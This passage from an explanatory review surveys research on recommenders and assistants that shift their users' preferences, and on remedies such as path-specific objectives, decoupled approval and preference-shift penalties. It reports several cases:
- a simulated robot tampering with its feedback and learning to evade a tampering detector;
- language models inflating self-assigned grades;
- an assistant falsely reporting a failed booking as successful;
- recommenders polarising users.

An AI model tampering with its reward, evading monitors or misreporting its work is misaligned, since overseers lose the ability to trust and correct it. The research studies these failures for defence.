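All this makes it hard to keep people in charge of the learning. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance.

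### Why these remedies mostly fail for recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender breaks an assumption behind most of these designs. Direct learning, the counterfactual design and the preserving variant of current-reward optimisation all require that the hidden settings that determine reward do not affect what happens next in the program's environment. On a media platform, the hidden settings are the user's interests, and what happens next is the user's clicks. Interests affect clicks, and the recommender needs a record of those clicks to learn anything.

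They make an exception for the ignoring variant. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, had described a version of it for recommenders. Designers build a model of the user's tastes, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, not the clicks the user makes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing a strong-left user a right-wing article earned the recommender more clicks overall, because the user then clicked more often on left-wing ones. With a frozen model, showing the right-wing article still lowers the expected clicks for that recommendation from 0.4 to 0.1, but each later left-wing article still scores 0.4, so the recommender never makes up the loss.

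A frozen model can go out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics through a friend would still get few political articles. If designers update the model from the user's clicks, the recommender can again gain by changing what the user clicks on. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers would need to know how preferences develop naturally and how to distinguish this from tampering, which nobody yet knows well enough.

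They also suggest that platforms serving several groups, such as users and the people who make the content, could use a separate model for each group's interests and apply reinforcement learning to every model except the users' one. Users' interests would then guide the recommendations without any part of the system learning to shape those interests for later engagement. They offer this as a direction for research and did not test it. A model that planned ahead for the content makers could still learn to change the audience if that helped them.

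Their argument against the counterfactual design is a strong criticism of the existing proofs, but it doesn't rule out the underlying idea. A designer can let interests affect clicks and still calculate the reward as if those interests had developed under a default.

### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle* (designers can't easily write a reward for it) and *manipulable* (deliberate action can easily do harm through it). Their examples include a person's political beliefs, which may have no proper ranking, or which designers may not be the right people to rank. A share price can be delicate for another reason, since the law may forbid anyone to move it deliberately.

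A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state, here the person's state. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the person's state would develop after it. The system then gets the reward its real action would have earned from a person in that state. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, where U is total reward, a is the action, ā is the default and Z is the delicate state, the system maximises U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a).

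Suppose a reader clicks on 30 per cent of gardening posts and 10 per cent of political ones, but seeing a single political post raises their click rate on political posts to 60 per cent. A recommender has two posts to show, and the default is gardening.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks, ordinary objective | Expected clicks, path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
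| Politics, politics | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The ordinary objective favours politics because the first post changes the reader's taste. The path-specific objective scores the second post as if the reader's taste had not changed, so it favours gardening.

Another reader clicks on 35 per cent of political posts from the start. Politics scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 even under the path-specific objective, so the recommender shows two political posts. By showing the first, it raises this reader's click rate to 60 per cent too, even though the increase adds nothing to its score.

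Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state be *stable*, so that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random handling, or even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people keep thinking for themselves under influences from many directions. But they also say that stability would fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that radicalises them, which they think is possible.

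In another of their examples, a robot has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and earns 10. A path-specific learner that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

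If that learner sometimes acts at random, it may accidentally knock the person into the river and then take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since a system should respond to the world as it is. In Bob's case, a recommender that converted him by accident would then treat his new taste as given and cater to it.

### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which readers grow more interested in the topics they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the service to influence readers' loyalty, because they thought a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They then used population-based training, choosing which recommenders to copy by a path-specific score. They tried three defaults.

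| Default | How the person's state is assumed to develop | Version in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | It stays as it was | Readers keep their initial interests |
| Policy baseline | As it would under a policy the designers trust | Readers see random recommendations |
| State baseline | By a rule for natural change | Each reader's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |

The frozen taste model uses the fixed state, and the counterfactual design of Armstrong and colleagues uses a policy baseline.

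Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three defaults slowed the drift in readers' interests, the policy baseline slightly more than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

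The simulated readers' interests still drifted under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The readers were designed to have unstable interests, so path-specific training removes only the drift that the incentive added. How much it would help on a real platform depends on the size of that added drift, which cannot be determined from existing studies of feeds.

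A real platform would also have trouble calculating the score, because it depends on a history that never happens, in which the reader's taste develops as if they had seen gardening posts while everything else responds to the political posts. No experiment can measure effects in such a history beyond a single step, although designers can compute them in a simulator or estimate them under further assumptions. Designers must also observe at least part of the person's state, which is hard for beliefs.

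The method doesn't require knowing a person's true preferences, since nobody has to say which tastes are better. But someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Their own list illustrates the difficulty. It leaves out loyalty, and a recommender that is free to pursue loyalty has an incentive to encourage compulsive use as well as satisfaction.

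### Asking about an action other than the one taken

The designs described so far change which version of the person does the scoring. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead change the question the person answers.

In *decoupled approval*, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the person to rate the other. Training uses only this rating and applies it to the rated action. The person rates the action on what they see as its long-term merits, so training can consider only the immediate rating and still produce farsighted behaviour if the person judges well.

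Suppose a program can help its user, which the user rates 5, or tamper, which the user would rate 0. Tampering also adds 10 to any rating the user gives at that moment. The program currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action | Rating when the program asks about what it did | Average rating when it asks about a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 5 | 5 + ½ × 10 = 10 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

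With ordinary questions, tampering receives the bonus it creates and scores 5 points higher than helping. With decoupled questions, both actions receive the bonus equally often, so helping scores 5 points higher, the same lead it has in the user's honest opinion. In one version of the method, each rating raises the probability of the rated action in proportion to the rating. A bonus that is the same on average for every action pushes all the probabilities up equally, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1.

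Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where a robot collects apples. The world stores the robot's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the robot can corrupt the feedback by moving a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the robot received feedback that differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

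| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward that the blocks could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

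The robot in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental knocks. Replacing ordinary reward with myopic approval produced most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78 per cent to 26 or 18. Robots trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, but they used them when gathering apples brought them close. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

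The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by a robot trained without the penalty. When the penalty was added to training, the robot learned to evade the detector by nudging the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone recognising tampering.

These results needed far more feedback than people could give. Training took about 100 million steps, and the approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with incorruptible rewards. A human rater would also find decoupled questions harder, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, because the rater would have to imagine the results of an action the program didn't take.

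### When the bonus is not the same for every action

The proof behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise their own ratings in particular. Changing someone's preferences often has this effect. Conversion makes Bob like conspiracy videos and dislike being left alone, rather than making him rate every action more generously.

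Suppose a system meets many people like Bob, each for the first time. It shows a video with probability p and otherwise does nothing. It then asks for a rating of one of these two actions, drawn separately. Those who have just seen a video rate videos +100 and being left alone −100, while the others rate videos −100 and being left alone +10. The average ratings are:

- videos: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
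- being left alone: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Videos score higher once p exceeds 110/310, or about 35 per cent. A system that starts below that level learns to leave people alone, while one that starts above it learns to convert them. Decoupling still helps, because a system rated on the action it had just taken would receive +100 for videos and +10 for doing nothing, and would learn to convert people wherever it started. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantee could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and this example is consistent with that. But a system that has already learned from its users' ratings to flatter them may start above the threshold.

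When there is no fixed preference to recover, decoupled approval in effect collects feedback from whichever versions of the person the system is currently producing. That feedback mostly reflects people's original preferences if the system usually leaves them unchanged, and their new preferences if it usually changes them.

REALab couldn't have revealed this problem. Moving a block can shift all later feedback by a constant or disturb the current feedback, but according to Kumar and colleagues, who built the platform, it can't permanently raise the feedback for only some actions. They think a method should pass REALab's test before anyone relies on it, but that passing doesn't show the method is safe. The robot can also gather apples without touching a block, as they note, but a chat assistant can't do its job without talking to the person who rates it.

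### Relatives of these designs in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried related methods on newer systems, though not with a rater whose preferences the system could change. *MONA* combines myopic training with approval from an overseer who considers an action's future effects. In its experiments, agents scored higher on the true reward and lower on the reward that ordinary training maximises, as one would expect if they had given up exploiting the difference between the two. The method works even when the overseer can't detect the exploitation. But as with other myopic methods, a single persuasive answer could still win over the person who rates it.

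*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested a kind of decoupling on two small language models that graded their own work in three tasks. The models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward, but not otherwise. This supports the principle that a system is less likely to corrupt a measurement that doesn't affect its reward. It is little evidence about systems that seek a person's approval, since these models could raise their grades by writing down a higher number, without changing anyone. The paper also warns that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether a company deploys them.

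The work closest to the counterfactual design is *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), which studies language models that give in to a confident user although their internal belief hasn't changed. Its method keeps a model's answer under pressure the same as its answer in a neutral context, while still letting the model respond to real evidence. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted when the pressure was worded in new ways, but it almost entirely stopped updating on evidence. A recommender that only kept its users' tastes from changing would make a similar mistake, because it would also block changes that users have good reason to make.

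Yang and Yeung can find their baseline by asking the same model the same question without the pressure. Nobody can do this with a person who has already used a system for a year, so designers would have to estimate that person's uninfluenced preferences from old records or from other people. Any error in the estimate would become part of the system's objective.

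## Can unwanted shifts be predicted and penalised before release?

Many remedies for unwanted influence need an estimate of how a person's preferences would have developed under a different system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to make such estimates from records that platforms already keep. Before releasing a new recommender, a platform would forecast how it would change users' preferences, compare the forecast with changes the platform considers harmless, and train the recommender to stay close to those.

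### From past choices to a forecast

The method represents each user's preferences and each item as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the user's engagement with the item. If the first number stands for jazz and the second for folk, a user at (0.8, 0.6) has an engagement of 0.8 with a pure jazz song, (1, 0), and 0.6 with a pure folk song, (0, 1).

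The platform can't observe the user's list. It records only which items it showed and which one the user chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records. The network takes a user's history and outputs an estimate of their present preferences, in the form of probabilities. A fixed formula called the *choice model* then turns that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next set of items. Training compares the prediction with the actual choice and adjusts the network, which gradually learns how preferences change as well as what they are.

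To forecast the effect of an unreleased recommender, the platform repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender selects a set of items.
3. The program draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the items and the choice to the history and starts again.

Averaging many such runs gives the expected course of the user's preferences. Earlier recommenders may already have changed the preferences of existing users, so a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices. A third then simulates how those initial preferences would have developed under another recommender.

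All of this depends on the choice model, which the designers have to assume. Here, the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the items shown, multiplied by e^(β × engagement), where β measures how consistently people follow their tastes. Suppose a user sees equal amounts of folk and jazz and picks folk 73 per cent of the time. The model predicts this both for a user who likes folk only slightly more (a difference of 0.25) and chooses consistently (β = 4), and for one who likes it much more (a difference of 1) and chooses erratically (β = 1).

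Carroll and colleagues tested a somewhat wrong choice model and found that the estimates were still fairly accurate. They also suggest treating poor predictions of choices as a warning sign, since a wrong model tends to predict less accurately. But that check can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices. If a choice model ignores an item's position on the page, a new layout could also look like a new taste. This is a serious risk because position strongly affected viewing on Netflix.

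### Safe shifts

A platform can't tell from a forecast alone which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few *safe shifts* instead of defining bad changes. These are ways people might change over time that designers are willing to trust. A large departure from them calls for investigation, though it may be harmless.

They use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people's tastes change anyway. The second is meant to represent natural change, ideally how tastes would develop if the user knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers substitute the preferences the user would develop if a recommender showed them random items.

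The penalised objective adds three terms at each step t:

r(uₜ) + ν₁ × r(u₀) + ν₂ × r(uₜ^random)

Each r is a value for the same item, which the user picks at step t under the new recommender. The first term uses the user's preferences at that moment, so it measures ordinary engagement. The second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have had by then if they had been shown random items. ν₁ and ν₂ weight the two baselines, and both are 1 in the experiments.

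The formula only adds terms, but maximising it is equivalent to maximising engagement minus a penalty. The distance from each baseline is defined as r(uₜ) minus the item's value under that baseline. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement leaves a third of the sum of all three terms, so maximising this penalised engagement also maximises the sum.

The three terms are the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives from the later paper about Bob, added together. If Bob would have kept his original views, converting him over three steps scores 100 by his ratings at the time and −300 on each of the other two terms, a total of −500. Leaving him alone scores 30 on each term, a total of 90. But a large enough gain in his ratings at the time can outweigh the penalty. If the converted Bob rated every viewing +300 instead of +100, converting him would score higher over six or more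 steps.

### What the penalty did to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because only then could they compare its estimates with true preferences. Each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Users start near 130° but choose most consistently around two other points, 80° (β = 1) and 270° (β = 4). If a feed showed every kind of item equally, a user at 270° would average about 0.86 engagement per item, compared with 0.45 at 80°. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving users from near 130° to 270°.

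The researchers modelled the users' tastes by adapting an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. These users also overestimate how much of their future feed will be whatever is most common now. If the feed is 60 per cent folk and 40 per cent jazz, they expect about 77 per cent folk next time. Showing them mostly one kind of item therefore shifts their tastes towards it.

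The network learned from 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, and the researchers held back the rest to check its predictions. They also trained recommenders with and without the penalty. The first results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with exact knowledge of how preferences change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items | Combined score |
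|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary, myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised, long horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Penalised, myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences towards 270°, and the ordinary myopic one did so less strongly. Random items would score about 0 by a user's initial preferences, so with a score of −0.08, the ordinary long-horizon recommender left users with items that were no better than random by those preferences. With the long-horizon penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines.

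The combined score is weak evidence for the penalty because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it. A program trained on the sum of three numbers ought to achieve a higher sum than one trained only on the first. The separate columns are more informative because they show the penalty's drawbacks. Long-horizon engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below the level of the ordinary myopic recommender. The paper describes the loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

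The columns also show a flaw in the distance measure. Items from the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 under users' current preferences and 6.21 under their initial ones. The distance from their initial preferences is therefore 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, although a true distance can't be negative. These users' preferences had drifted a little while the recommender kept serving their old tastes, and the objective rewarded it for doing so. This is a mild form of lock-in, a risk that Carroll and colleagues hope to limit by combining several measures.

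The measure can also miss a change altogether. If a user's taste moves from 130° to 70° while they choose items at 100°, the items suit the old and new tastes equally well, so the distance is zero.

### When the platform has only the learned model

A real platform wouldn't know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders entirely inside the learned model and used that model to estimate the combined scores.

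| Long-horizon recommender | True combined score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Ordinary, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when training took place in the learned model, and the estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders far ahead. But the model made its largest errors on the recommenders that most needed catching, and it overestimated their safety. It gave one a score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. These errors probably arose because those recommenders led users into states that the past records seldom covered.

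A platform deciding whether a single recommender is safe enough to release needs an accurate score as well as a correct ranking. The ranking was also easy here because the gaps were wide. The paper gives no estimates for the myopic recommenders, so it is unclear whether the learned model would have detected the smaller difference between 6.33 and 9.69.

The records were also unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that chose at random among feeds that each showed mostly one kind of item. The other half came from one that showed an even mixture 80 per cent of the time, and that mixture is close to the random baseline the network later had to predict. Ordinary platform records contain mostly items that an earlier recommender predicted the user would like. The nearest real equivalent may be *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset for which researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into feeds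 on the Chinese app Kuaishou for two weeks. But those users still saw their normal recommendations too, so the data don't show how tastes develop on random videos alone.

A company could also use a good forecast to change its users. The ordinary recommender trained inside the learned model scored −1.24 when judged by users' initial preferences, even worse than the one trained on the simulated users themselves. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) uses a similar simulation with the stated aim of guiding users towards chosen items. In its simulator, each item a user likes moves their preferences a fifth of the way towards that item.

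### Is a random feed natural?

Showing users random items removes the recommender's control over how they develop without giving them that control. People without a recommender ask friends, search for things and follow writers they trust, which is nothing like drawing at random from a catalogue. The simulated users also have to pick something from every set of items, whereas real people shown a random feed would often close the app.

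The effect of a random feed also depends on the catalogue. The simulation's catalogue contains every kind of item in equal amounts, and random items still moved users towards 80°. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect whatever people upload most. If half the uploads were celebrity gossip, the "natural" user would grow fonder of gossip, and a recommender that introduced someone to chemistry would look suspicious by comparison.

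Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding or Manipulation* that how manipulative a recommender appears depends heavily on the baseline. They built simulated users from real records of the Chinese company NetEase Games and compared each user's ranked list of favourites before and after a series of recommendations, scoring the shift from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks scored 0.77, but one that always served users' initial preferences scored 0.65, so most of the change would have occurred anyway. Both recommenders would look highly manipulative if measured against initial preferences alone.

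Zhu and colleagues also trained four recommenders on the click-maximiser's records. These caused shifts of about 0.76, close to the click-maximiser's own. A platform that trains on its own past records may therefore unintentionally reproduce its earlier influence.

### A cap instead of a price

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would limit influence rather than charge for it. In their scheme a system seeks to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints. One of these, *bounded influence*, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

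Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Here d is some measure of distance. The total of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. A small enough δ would rule out converting Bob, however much he enjoyed his videos afterwards.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person can ever be from the baseline. With δ at 2 points, a music service could move a listener 2 points in a day but could never help them move 3 points, even over ten years. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the person's distance from the baseline grows from one step to the next.

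The budget has a similar difficulty, because a lasting change uses some of it at every step. If a listener comes to like folk 2 points more than they otherwise would have and B is 100, the budget runs out after 50 steps. From then on, the service could stay within the budget only by returning the listener's taste to what it would have been without the service. The formula also compares averages, so it might register no influence from a system that is equally likely to push a moderate to the far left or the far right.

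The formula is a first sketch, and other versions could fix some of these problems. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not specify the distance, the budget or the baseline. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, which is more sensible than random lessons. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already heading for harm, as in addiction.

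### From simulations to real people

No published study appears to have applied the 2022 penalty to live users. The closest work on a real platform is an older Facebook paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, which models users who drift towards what they are shown and tests ways of limiting the bad effects on a large video recommender. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, some of them at Meta, 2024) presents a method for weighing clicks against harmful viewing as users' interests change, but tests it on partly artificial film data.

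Researchers can also search real records for signs of influence after the fact. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that it took more and more rating activity for a user's loss of interest in a genre to show. The data cover only the 50,626 users who did change and don't include Amazon's recommendations, so they can't show that its recommender was the cause.

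Forecasting users' behaviour before release is already practical. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated new YouTube Music users to test ways of asking about their tastes, and the simulations reliably predicted the main results after launch. Google could check those predictions because it can measure what users do. It has no comparable measure of what they have come to want, so a platform could confirm only the behavioural part of a preference forecast.

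For chat assistants, the obvious substitute for a learned user model is another language model playing the user, but these simulated users give feedback that is too positive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same tasks, and the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

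*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) identifies a problem that matters even more for forecasting change. When researchers vary what happens to a simulated user, the language model simulating that user may also change who the user is. Suppose it simulates one user who talks to a flattering assistant and another who talks to a blunt one. It may infer that the first is someone who seeks flattery, and the difference between the two would then look like an effect of the assistant. The paper finds some evidence that better models are more prone to this.

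Assistants also have no obvious counterpart to the random feed, since nobody would keep using one that gave random answers. An assistant without personalisation is a more realistic baseline. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used one in an experiment with 992 people who asked for advice daily for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the assistant came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. A penalty measured against that baseline would have missed these changes, because the baseline assistant caused them too.

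## What makes influence on a person's judgement legitimate?

The strictest rule would forbid a system to have any influence on the people who judge it. It would need no baseline and no theory of well-being. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that some researchers have come close to this rule by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm.

The rule fails because useful answers change people's judgement. A programmer who asks an assistant about a function and learns that it crashes on an empty list will think worse of the function. A system that chooses maths exercises is rewarded when pupils learn, so it has an incentive to change what they believe, and without that incentive it would be useless. The pupils may even have asked for that change.

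Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the wording deliberately isn't manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) challenges this reasoning with the example of a crowded subway car. The passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push someone competing with him for a job out of the door.

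### When there is a fact to check

Suppose a grader estimates how many of 100 cases a program can handle, and the true number is 40. The grader first guesses 70. The assistant that wrote the program explains how it works, including a known fault, and the grader lowers the guess to 50, which reduces the error from 30 to 10. If the assistant had instead filled the code with confident comments and the guess had risen to 90, the error would have grown to 50.

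A smaller error in one case isn't enough to show that the influence was good. Confident comments might move a grader from a first guess of 20 to the correct figure of 40, but the same comments would have raised the guess for a program that handled nothing. An honest explanation would have been different if the program had been worse. Developers can test for this by comparing graders' scores with test results over many programs, some sound and some broken, with and without the assistant's explanations. If the explanations raise scores for broken programs as much as for sound ones, they aren't helping graders tell the two apart.

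This comparison doesn't work for the diner whose expectation fell, because no fact about how much the diner ought to enjoy the meal makes either the old rating or the new one more accurate. Most accounts of manipulation are based instead on how the influence works, which people can study without knowing whether the new taste is better.

### Influence that people don't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

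On this account, persuasion and coercion are both open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can assess, and a robber makes clear what will happen to anyone who refuses. Deception is one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by falsely claiming that their mother is about to visit.

The account works well when people don't realize what a company knows about them. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If a company did, a teenager who saw a diet advertisement at a low moment wouldn't know why it appeared then, and so couldn't allow for the timing. Susser and colleagues think people can usually take an influence into account once they know about it.

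Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hides neither the pressure nor the purpose, yet nagging is commonly thought manipulative. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) make the same point about guilt trips in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, though they consider covertness a good rough indicator of manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. That is plausible for a sigh over dinner, but not for nagging, which involves no attempt to hide the pressure.

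It is also hard to define covert influence for AI systems, because their users understand so little about them. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, it is unclear whether the person must be unaware of how the system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. If not understanding the mechanism is enough to make influence covert, a good maths tutor built on a neural network influences its pupils covertly. If influence is covert only when people don't know that a recommender is recommending things, hardly any feed is covert. Researchers can't settle the matter by asking users what they noticed, since the question may itself prompt them to say that they noticed something.

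Susser and colleagues consider the loss of autonomy the deepest harm of manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, evidence that an app manipulates its users is not enough to show that it has reduced their autonomy.

### Influence that gets round reason

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond cases like a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking, and such messages work less well than people imagine. It leaves out guilt trips, for instance, which work by giving people something to think about.

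A looser version counts every non-rational influence as illegitimate, which is too broad. It would rule out graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for an interview, all examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The account could treat appropriate emotions as part of reason, so that appealing to a smoker's fear of a real danger would be acceptable. But then somebody has to say which emotions are appropriate, and that is close to the question the account was meant to answer.

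Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in both ways, by lying to him and by making him jealous without cause. The account also fits the assistant that learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. It is less useful for a change of taste, because there is no agreed ideal for whether a person should like jazz more than folk.

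Nagging doesn't obviously give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion either. In a later account (2025), Noggle therefore treats manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. A parent who gives in to nagging makes the mistake of acting against their better judgement.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits trained systems better. On his account, manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reason to do so. Training on ratings works in much the same way, because a thumbs-up makes an answer more likely whether the user liked its evidence or its flattery. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) adds that influence with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means, and that an AI system's influence may have no human intention behind it.

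However, the way developers train a system doesn't determine how each of its answers influences the user. If the users of a chemistry tutor happen to reward only clear explanations, it will learn to explain clearly. It would be odd to call those explanations manipulative just because the same training would have rewarded flattery if users had liked it. Klenk's account is more convincing as a criticism of developers who never check what their system has learned.

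### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

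An incentive alone isn't enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. Leaving out intent would also make the definition too broad. It would include a recommender that tries actions at random during training and happens once to do something covert, harmful and profitable, but never repeats it.

Intent is hard to measure. One definition in the paper, from Henry Ashton, requires that the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender had alternatives and benefited from polarising its users. But it observed only their clicks, and its learning method stored estimates of future reward instead of explicit predictions about people, so researchers can't directly check whether it foresaw the polarisation.

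Behaviour is easier to test. Researchers can change what an influence achieves and see whether the system acts differently in response. The simulation provided such a test with its centrist user, whose opinions couldn't change, and the recommender treated that user differently.

The paper's definition of harm compares how well off a person is with a baseline, which is how well off they would have been without the action. Manipulation can also occur without harm. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, partly because changing a default takes effort. The policy may be good, but it registers people without their having to think about organ donation.

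If a definition requires all four features, it has to rely mainly on harm to separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. An AI maths tutor can have an incentive to change its pupils, adapt its methods to that end, and choose exercises by a rule that no pupil understands. Only the lack of harm distinguishes it from a recommender that polarises its users. People will mostly agree that polarisation is harmful and learning maths is not. But to apply the definition to Bob's change from jazz to folk, they would first have to agree on whether it left him worse off.

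### Taking part in one's own change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the researcher Nora Ammann calls a change illegitimate when people lack the ability to determine it for themselves and correct its course, or when something seriously impedes that ability.

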